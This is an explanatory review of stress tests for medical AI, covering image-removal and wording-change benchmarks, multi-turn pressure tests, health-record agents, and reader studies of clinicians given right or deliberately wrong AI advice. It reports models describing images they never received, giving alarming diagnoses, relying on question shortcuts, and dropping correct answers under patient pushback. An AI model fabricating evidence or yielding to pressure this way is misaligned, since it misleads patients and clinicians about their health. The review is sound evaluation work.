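A model should be tested with changes to the question that should leave the answer the same and with changes that should alter it. Without the second kind of test, a model that gives every patient the same answer would pass, just as it would pass a repeatability test. In both kinds of test, the tester must subtract the ordinary variation between runs before attributing a difference in answers to the change in the question.

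### The Microsoft stress tests

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) put six models through six kinds of stress test. The questions came from two multiple-choice sets, named after the journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*, which pair a short case with one or more medical images. The researchers first removed the images, then repeated this on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many of these consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and five options, so guessing would score 20%.

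The table shows accuracy (%) with the image and then without it. The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly either way.

| Model | JAMA | NEJM | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 → 78.4 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 58.9 → 33.7 |
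| GPT-4o | 69.9 → 68.9 | 66.9 → 37.3 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that many JAMA questions can be answered from the text alone. They interpret the scores of 34–38% in the last column as evidence of shortcuts, such as memorised questions or diagnoses that often appear together. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, and they suggest that refusing may be more appropriate.

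Next they changed the answer options on the same 175 questions. These are GPT-5's results:

| Change | Accuracy without the image | Accuracy with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options reordered | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced with "Unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| One wrong option replaced with an irrelevant one | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 20.0% | 90.9% |

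The evidence on reordering answer options is weak. After reordering, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without the images, which Gu and colleagues attribute to reliance on the position of the answers. With the images, it got eight more right, which they think may be partly chance. Chance could explain much of either change. Gu and colleagues also report that all models scored lower without images after reordering, but o4-mini's score did not change.

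Replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones gives a clearer result. Without the image, accuracy fell steadily to the level of guessing, so the original options must have contained clues. Question writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, and a model can also recognise a memorised question from its options. With the image, accuracy rose because irrelevant options are easy to rule out, as they would be for a doctor.

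In the fifth test, the researchers changed the correct answer to 40 questions by replacing each image with one showing a condition listed among the wrong options. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder.

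The published examples support both explanations. When an image of porphyria replaced one of dermatomyositis, four of the five models still answered dermatomyositis. But when an image of a cerebral aneurysm replaced one of a Chiari malformation (a defect at the base of the skull), all five answered Paget disease, which matched neither image. The models may have misread the aneurysm image, or the image may have been a poor example.

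Finally, the researchers asked the models for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions. This lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. The researchers also found explanations in which a model reached the right answer by describing features that were not in the image.

Gu and colleagues average the results of the first five tests into a robustness score, which is hard to interpret and much less informative than the separate results. A model loses marks when its accuracy falls without the image, but also when its accuracy on the image-dependent questions stays above chance. A model that used images properly would therefore lose marks on the first test. Models also lose marks for doing better when all the wrong options are irrelevant.

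### Whether answering without the image is a fault

Doctors often have a good idea of the diagnosis before they see a scan. A model that answers a detailed JAMA case without the image may likewise be inferring the diagnosis from the patient's history, which is legitimate. The prompts also told the models to reply with only an option, so a model could not point out the missing image without breaking that instruction. Gu and colleagues themselves call educated guessing "not unreasonable" when the text offers so little information.

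This defence does not apply when a model describes an image it was never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about missing images, without telling them to choose an option. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro favoured disease over normal findings, and urgent conditions such as heart attack and melanoma were among its most common answers. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a frightening diagnosis that was not based on any image.

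Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 the same questions without images. In one, they left out the image without saying so. In the other, they told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower in most categories with the second approach. If the model had only been making sensible inferences from the text, the warning should have made little difference. The researchers suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if an image were present, but they have not observed this mechanism directly.

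Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the tested models can answer without its image. For one microscopy benchmark, that left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The filter also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions, even if the text contained no clues. All three models answered the remaining questions incorrectly from the text alone, which helps to explain a score below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models involved in the filtering.

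A fairer test would let the model answer freely, accept a provisional diagnosis that says the image is missing, and fail any answer that describes the image's contents.

### Typing errors, tone and gender in patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, ran same-answer tests on messages from patients. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions, after removing cases in which the patient's sex was medically relevant. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

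The researchers changed each message in nine ways and ran each version three times. They also reran the original message to measure how often the advice changed without rewording, and subtracted that rate from the results. The table shows the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points. "Care reduced" means that the model advised the patient to stay at home only after the message was changed. The last column includes only the cases where clinicians' answers showed that this advice was wrong.

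| Change to the message | Advice changed | Care reduced | Care wrongly reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
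| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Advice about visits and tests changed less. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so corrections elsewhere must have offset the new mistakes. But in a separate set of 1,333 exam-style cases, seven of the changes lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 5 to 9 points, including when the model had to question a simulated patient.

For most of the changes, the models were also more likely to stop recommending a visit for women than for men, including when the visit was necessary. With extra spaces, they made about 7% more errors for women. The researchers then removed all signs of gender, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and found gaps between the patients it took for men and those it took for women. However, the men and women had different complaints, which may explain some of these gaps.

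The result for colourful language is the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret, because a model that changes its advice may be responding correctly to a change in meaning. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a later project, includes the instructions given to the rewriting model. For colourful language, they ask for words like "really" and "very", but a patient whose headache is "very bad" has reported something different from one whose headache is "bad". The instruction for uncertain language has the same problem, because it adds words like "possibly" and "maybe", which can turn a definite symptom into a doubtful one.

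### Checking a changed question with clinicians

To check whether a changed question justifies a different answer, clinicians can answer it without seeing the model's answers. In the MedPerturb project, 36 medical students did this, and none saw two versions of the same case. Their answers varied less than the models' when gender or style changed, but more when a language model had summarised the case. A summary can leave out or play down clinical details, so the different answers may have been justified.

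The same group repeated the exercise with ten physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They collected three physicians' answers to each version of a case and took the majority answer to the original as correct. On the original cases, GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate and the physicians were 90.5% accurate. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points.

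The researchers then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after rewording. On these cases, averaged over four changes of tone and gender, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. This is good evidence that the models reacted to wording that did not change physicians' decisions. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is little evidence of how consistent they are, because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians' majority answer did not change.

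A tester could check a set of questions like this:

1. Decide which answer matters, such as "emergency department today" or "manage at home".
2. Give the original to one group of clinicians and the changed version to another. Neither group should see the model's output or know what the test is changing.
3. Show both versions side by side to a further clinician, and ask whether any symptom, its severity or its timing has changed.
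4. For a same-answer test, keep the pair only if the two groups agree and the further clinician finds no relevant difference. For a changed-answer test, each group must agree on its own answer, and the two answers must differ.
5. Finalise the questions before running the model, and report how many pairs the clinicians rejected.

Blinding matters because a reviewer who has just seen the model fail may look for a reason to excuse or condemn it. The side-by-side reading also matters, because two versions that lead to the same broad advice can still differ medically. *Sense and Sensitivity* acknowledges that its own yes-or-no questions can miss such differences.

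Clinicians' answers can also vary when the question stays the same. If each doctor independently answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, the majority of three will be right 97.2% of the time. Two such groups, one answering the original questions and the other the reworded versions, will disagree on about 5% of pairs even if the rewording changed nothing. If each doctor is right only 80% of the time, the groups will disagree on about 19%. The tester can measure this background disagreement by giving some unchanged questions to both groups.

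Having clinicians read every version is expensive. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) uses a program to filter out rewordings that change the meaning, then a language model as a second check, then an audit by a clinical expert. This is practical for thousands of questions, but the expert should also review a sample of the rejected rewordings, in case the filters kept only the mildest changes.

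### What has improved in newer models

Recent models mostly recognise urgent cases however the patient words them. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. On its test of clinical urgency, rewording the patient's account changed only 5.1% of each model's judgements. However, GPT-5's score on the study's own index fell by 39% when the wording was emotional, and in 5 of 40 cases containing a contradiction it was the only model to abandon a correct answer.

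*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each varied in 16 ways. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Messages that played down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7, according to *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, a summary by the medical reference service epocrates (2026). That would raise a 10% chance of such advice to about 57%. Race and gender had no significant effect, but the test does not rule out smaller differences.

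The answer format may explain part of the failure. The test required one of four letters and told the tool not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave five other models an asthma emergency 25 times with the forced choice and 25 times without it:

| Model | Correct with forced choice | Correct in its own words |
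|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This table covers only one case. Across all 17 of their cases, natural patient messages raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. They also could not test ChatGPT Health itself. When they used the original test's prompts for two emergencies, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of each, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 versions of one and 9 of the other. Claude's answers varied most when the prompt played down the symptoms, so this kind of wording can still affect a model's advice.

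There is less evidence on whether typing errors and changes of tone still matter, because *Sense and Sensitivity*, though recent, tested older models.

### When one changed fact should change the diagnosis

Newer models still make many mistakes on changed-answer tests. For *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) had a clinical team write 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children. The two cases in each pair differ by the smallest change that makes a different diagnosis correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 82.0% of the original cases right, but got both cases right in only 60.8% of pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 77.4% and 57.6%. When either model got the original case right, it got the changed case wrong about a quarter of the time.

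Adewuyi and colleagues call this failure diagnostic fixation, meaning that the model keeps the original diagnosis after the facts change. But their main measure counts any wrong answer to the changed case, including one unrelated to the original diagnosis. GPT-4o, the only model with full counts, got the changed case wrong 36% of the time, both when it had got the original right (60 of 167 pairs) and when it had got it wrong (18 of 50). The changed cases may simply have been difficult. To demonstrate fixation, a tester would need to count how often the model repeated the original diagnosis.

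### Long conversations

Patients can also push back on an answer, and testing how a model responds takes several turns. *MedPRESS* (2026) starts with a question that invites the model to agree with an unsafe claim, then adds four rounds of pressure. Models agreed with the claim in 5.9% of first answers, and this rose to 58.5% after the patient cited personal experience and 75.7% by the final direct challenge. In one round the patient cites outside evidence, and expecting the model to keep its answer there is fair only if that evidence should not persuade a doctor.

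A model should be willing to change its answer, because patients sometimes supply a correction. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested 17 models with both correct and incorrect suggestions. Models that had at first declined to choose an answer switched to either kind at nearly the same rate, which reached 50%. Showing that the models barely distinguished between the two required testing both, since switching would have looked like gullibility if every suggestion were incorrect and like a sensible willingness to learn if every suggestion were correct.

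*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real exchanges between patients and physicians. By the third turn, GPT-5 had lost 11% of its first-turn performance and Claude Haiku had lost 27.5%. Each turn contains a new question, so part of the decline may come from harder questions. Asking the same follow-up question with and without the earlier conversation would show how much the conversation itself affects performance.

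### Agents that search health records

An agent with access to a hospital database can run a correct search and still answer a question whose premise the records do not support. In an example from *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's blood potassium rose above 6.0. The records show a dose at 09:00 and the high potassium result at 10:00, with no insulin afterwards. One response gave the 09:00 dose, but the correct response is that there was no such dose.

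Qiao and colleagues built 5,486 pairs of questions from real hospital records. One question in each pair has an answer, and the other differs in one condition that the records do not meet. They scored both questions, so an agent could not do well by always declining. They also required the agent to show evidence from the database that the condition was not met. Two reviewers audited 344 difficult pairs and judged about 92% of the questions valid, and the researchers corrected the problems the reviewers found.

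| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% |

These averages do not show how often a model got both questions in a pair right. For GPT-5.4, that rate could be from 34.1% to 55.8%, depending on how often it failed both questions in a pair. A hospital would want to know this rate because it measures how often the agent can tell an answerable question from a very similar unanswerable one.

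All of these models now have newer versions, which may do better. Telling the agents to check their evidence helped only a little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 6.1 points on unanswerable questions, and GPT-5.4 lost half a point. Training worked much better, raising Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 12.1% to 70.4% on answerable questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on unanswerable ones. The training covered the same kinds of question as the test, but half of the test pairs used query structures absent from the training.

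## Changing the clinician, the operator or the patient at the keyboard

Editing a patient's message can imitate some of the differences between people, but real people vary in more ways than a tester can script. Even when the model and the patient's illness stay the same, the result can change if a different person holds the ultrasound probe, decides what the correct diagnosis is, reads the AI's output, or types the question into a chatbot.

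| Person | What the tester varies | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, who takes the image or recording | novices and experts scan the same patients on the same machine | how far the AI's outputs differ, and how often they are wrong |
| Labeller, who sets the reference standard | several experts label the same cases separately, then again later | agreement between labellers, and the AI's score against each of them |
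| Reader, who acts on the AI's output | several clinicians read the same cases with and without AI, or with right and wrong advice | accuracy of the clinicians' final decisions |
| User, who types the question | many people describe the same case in their own words | the users' final decisions, compared with the model's answer to the full case |

### Novices and experts scanning the same patients

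An ultrasound image depends on how the operator holds and tilts the probe. Gallant, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented Point of Care Ultrasound in Intensive Care Unit Patients*, gave two hours of training to 30 novices, most of whom had never held a probe. The novices and an expert with 26 years' experience then scanned the same 10 intensive-care patients with a commercial AI tool. The tool guides the operator to the right view and estimates the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat.

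The ICC between the novices and the expert was 0.88 for one view of the heart, 0.90 for another, and 0.94 for the average of the two. These figures are rough because there were only 10 patients (the 95% confidence interval for the 0.88 is 0.57 to 0.97). The design also favoured the novices. The expert talked them through any scan they could not finish in five minutes, and the analysis seems to have averaged the results of all the novices who scanned a patient, typically about three. In practice, one novice would scan each patient, and a single novice's estimate would vary more than an average.

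The AI gave similar estimates for novices and the expert, but it was often wrong. In 65 other patients, all scanned by the expert, it detected only 15 of the 27 with an ejection fraction of 40% or less when it used the easier view. In the 10 patients scanned by both, the novices and the expert generally got similar estimates even when these differed from the conventional scan. A hospital that looked only at the ICCs might let novices do the scans and trust a normal result, but trusting that result would be unsafe even if an expert did the scan.

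*Diagnosing Sarcopenia with AI-Aided Ultrasound (DINOSAUR)*, a pilot study of muscle scans, reported an ICC of 0.776 between a novice and an experienced sonographer. The experienced operator's readings tended to be higher, possibly because the two pressed the probe differently. This difference is a condition effect, like one caused by changing the scanner.

Larger studies often change the operator and the AI guidance together. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) compared two scans of each of 240 patients, one by a nurse with no ultrasound experience using AI guidance and one by an expert without it. Cardiologists judged all the nurses' scans good enough to assess the size and function of the main pumping chamber. For the large vein that returns blood to the heart, 78.3% of the nurses' scans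 were good enough, compared with 98.3% of the experts'. The study cannot show how the nurses would have done without guidance, or the experts with it. *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (2025) has the same limitation.

Adding the two missing groups can change the conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* tested novice and experienced trainees, each with and without AI guidance, on a view of the upper abdomen. Guidance did not significantly change image quality in either group, while experience clearly improved it. Guidance also raised the novices' median scan time from 53 to 85 seconds. The nurses performed a different task, so this result doesn't show that guidance was useless to them.

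An adequate image also does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes this point about a well-known earlier study in which experts judged 98.8% of nurses' heart scans adequate for certain basic assessments. The study did not measure diagnostic accuracy.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

A model's score can change depending on who labels the test cases, even if its outputs stay the same. If a labeller is wrong, at random, on 10% of yes-or-no cases, a perfect model would score 90%, and a model that is right 95% of the time would score 86% (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10). Labelling errors can also make a model look better than it is. A model trained on one person's labels may copy that person's mistakes, and if the same person labels the test cases, those mistakes will count as correct.

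To measure this variation, several experts should label the same cases without seeing the AI's output or one another's answers, then label them again after a gap. *Intra‐ and interobserver agreement of proposed objective transvaginal ultrasound image‐quality scoring system* did this for a scoring system that developers could use to prepare data for AI. Six professionals rated the quality of 150 ultrasound images, then rated them all again at least a week later. Agreement between the raters was poor, so two AIs trained on different raters' scores would probably learn to reject different images.

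The tester can then score the AI against each expert's labels separately. If the AI agrees with each expert about as well as the experts agree with one another, the tester cannot tell from these labels whether the AI is better or worse than the experts. To find out, the tester would need a firmer reference standard, such as a biopsy or the patient's later clinical course.

### Reading the same cases with and without AI

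The usual way to find out whether AI helps clinicians is a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several clinicians read the same cases with and without it. For example, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* used 150 mammograms, half of them from women with breast cancer, and found a higher average AUROC with AI. Readers may remember a case they have already seen, so testers usually vary the order and leave a gap of several weeks between readings.

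Such a study has a sample of cases and a sample of readers, and the uncertainty in its result comes from both. In simplified form:

variance of the average effect = reader variance / R + case variance / C + remaining variance / (R × C)

R is the number of readers (clinicians) and C is the number of cases. Reader variance is how much the AI's effect differs between readers, and case variance is how much it differs between cases. The remaining variance is specific to each combination of reader and case, and includes ordinary repeat error.

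Suppose five radiologists read 200 cases, and AI raises their accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points. If the three variances are 16, 400 and 1,600, the variance of the average effect is 3.2 + 2.0 + 1.6 = 6.8. The standard error is 2.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 9.6. Leaving out the reader term would narrow the interval to between 0.8 and 8.2, and the benefit would wrongly appear significant.

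Adding cases cannot solve this problem, because with five readers the standard error cannot fall below √3.2, or 1.8 points. Twenty readers would bring it down to 1.8 points with the original 200 cases. A hospital could reasonably leave out the reader term if its own five radiologists took part and nobody else would ever use the AI, because the results would not need to generalise to other people.

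### How much AI's effect differs between radiologists

In March 2024, a team led from Harvard Medical School published a study in *Nature Medicine* on how AI affected 140 radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays drawn from a pool of 324 patients. For some readings, they could also see an AI model's estimates. The reference standard was the average estimate of five chest specialists.

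In one of the study's two designs, 107 radiologists read 30 cases with AI and 30 different cases without it, so nobody could remember a case from an earlier reading. In the other, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases under every condition, with two weeks between readings, which allowed a direct comparison on each case.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.3. These effects are sizeable given that average errors without AI were only 6.1 to 14.2 points. For judging whether the X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from a reduction of 5.6 points to an increase of 8.9. A senior author says in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* that "some are helped while others are hurt by it".

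Experience predicted poorly which radiologists would benefit from AI. The team used years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI to divide 136 radiologists into two groups. Error fell by 0.07 points in the group expected to benefit more and by 0.09 in the other. Dividing the radiologists by how much they had actually benefited gave a gap of 0.83 points between the groups. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the three characteristics could still account for perhaps half of that gap, but not all of it.

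Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much they benefited from it either, although a simpler analysis would have suggested that it did. Suppose two radiologists both have a true average error of 10 points, with or without AI. By chance, one has an average error of 12 and the other 8 on the cases they read unaided, and both average 10 with AI. The AI seems to have helped a weaker radiologist and harmed a stronger one, although the two are equally skilled and it had no effect on either.

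The Harvard team avoided this illusion, called regression to the mean, by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they used the same cases for both, a strong but false relationship appeared (p < 0.001). Any claim that the weakest doctors benefit most from AI needs to be checked for this mistake.

The accuracy of the AI's advice mattered more. The radiologists' error fell by an average of 0.7 points when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the reference standard, but rose by 16.8 points when the estimate was off by more than 80. The second figure is much less certain because it comes from only 371 readings, compared with about 176,000 for the first.

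### Giving radiologists wrong advice

Since large AI errors are rare, some researchers plant them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard grading for how suspicious it looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

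| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection against wrong advice in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. This doesn't contradict the Harvard result, because the Harvard team measured the overall effect of an AI that was usually close to the reference standard.

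Diagnostic Imaging reports as a limitation that nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions. Harder cases may therefore explain part of the drop. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the figures do not apply directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, of how a real product's mistakes affected readers. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

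Some of this fall in sensitivity may have occurred because readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, when they all read with AI. Such reluctance would also have raised specificity, which did rise from 21% without AI to 39% with it on 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious. Readers' sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help to settle this, because a general reluctance should have lowered it too.

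Eye tracking provides some support for the idea that the AI made readers less watchful. In the cancers that the AI missed, they fixated on 0.44 points per second, slightly fewer than the 0.47 without AI. The sources disagree about which cases had shorter fixations. AuntMinnie reports them for the missed cancers, while *Automation bias in action* (2026), the researchers' conference abstract, reports them for the AI's false alarms.

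In a separate study in Milan, readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### A model that is biased about one group of patients

A model can also make the same mistake about a whole group of patients. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of such a model on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They saw two written cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) gives the example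 of a model that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far each kind of advice moved that figure.

| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations were heatmaps of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on. Some heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. Without explanations, the loss from the biased model was about four times the gain from the ordinary one. If these effects carried over to a hospital, the benefit would disappear once about one patient in five received biased advice.

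### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group's recommendations had no errors, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

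The physicians scored 84.9% with the error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The course did not make the physicians immune to flawed AI advice, but it may have helped. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course made a difference. It also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

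A misleading case can fool both the doctor and the AI, so a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion has not necessarily been influenced by it. To distinguish influence from shared error, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had thirteen family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only about half.

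When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. Most of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway. The 17-point difference may reflect the AI's influence, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, a study could have attributed the full 55.8% to blind trust in AI.

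Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. However, the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, and the researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

The format of the advice may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 with its own errors left in. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a single diagnosis or a list of five possibilities were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

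When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 63–80% of the time if they saw a list of possible diagnoses, about 30% if they saw its reasoning, and 25–31% if they saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors catch errors, but the rate was about as low with little or no explanation, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. GPT-4 was also wrong on fewer cases when it gave its reasoning (four of 20) than when it gave a list (seven). In an analysis limited to cases where its diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, reasoning had no significant advantage.

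### Members of the public using a chatbot

People can also fail to benefit from correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

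The gap was much larger when Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied members of the public, in work that appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in *Nature Medicine*. They recruited 1,298 people and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked. The study used ten medical scenarios, and participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

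| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those who used their own sources. In the conversations, some participants left out details the model needed, while others did not act on a correct suggestion. Saving the conversations is therefore essential to this design. If the right condition never came up, the problem lies in what the person typed or what the model failed to ask. If it came up and the person ignored it, the model may need to give its advice more clearly.

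All three models date from 2024, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. More medical knowledge would do little to close the gap in identifying conditions, because the models on their own were already right 94.9% of the time. To close it, newer models would have to hold better conversations, for example by asking about missing symptoms. They have more room to improve at choosing the right level of care. Recent models' judgments of urgency hold up well when a message is reworded, but a reworded message usually still contains all the important facts, whereas the Oxford participants often left some out.

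Simulated patients would be a cheaper way to test new models, but they may be too cooperative. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, published in June 2026, tested six models on 1,273 exam cases. When a model questioned an ordinary simulated patient instead of reading the whole case at once, its accuracy changed by no more than 6 points. Accuracy fell markedly only when the patients showed cognitive biases (systematic errors in reasoning).

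Bean and colleagues also found that simulated patients did not predict the failures of real people. The most convincing test of whether the gap has closed would be to repeat the Oxford study with current models and real participants.

### Whether human variation is the model's fault

A developer could fairly object that none of this variation is the model's fault. No company can control how tired a radiologist is or what a patient forgets to type, and a good model could get a poor score because of the people using it.

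Patients receive the combined result of the clinician and the AI. If a radiologist would have found a cancer alone but misses it after the AI marks nothing, using the AI has harmed that patient, even if the radiologist should have looked harder. Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess argue in an editorial, summarised by AuntMinnie, that evaluation must move from algorithms alone to complete diagnostic systems. Regulators are interested in the human-AI team for similar reasons.

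Developers also influence human behaviour more than the objection suggests. They decide how suspicious a spot must be before the AI marks it, whether doctors see one diagnosis or five, and whether a chatbot asks follow-up questions. A reader or user test can include each of these choices.

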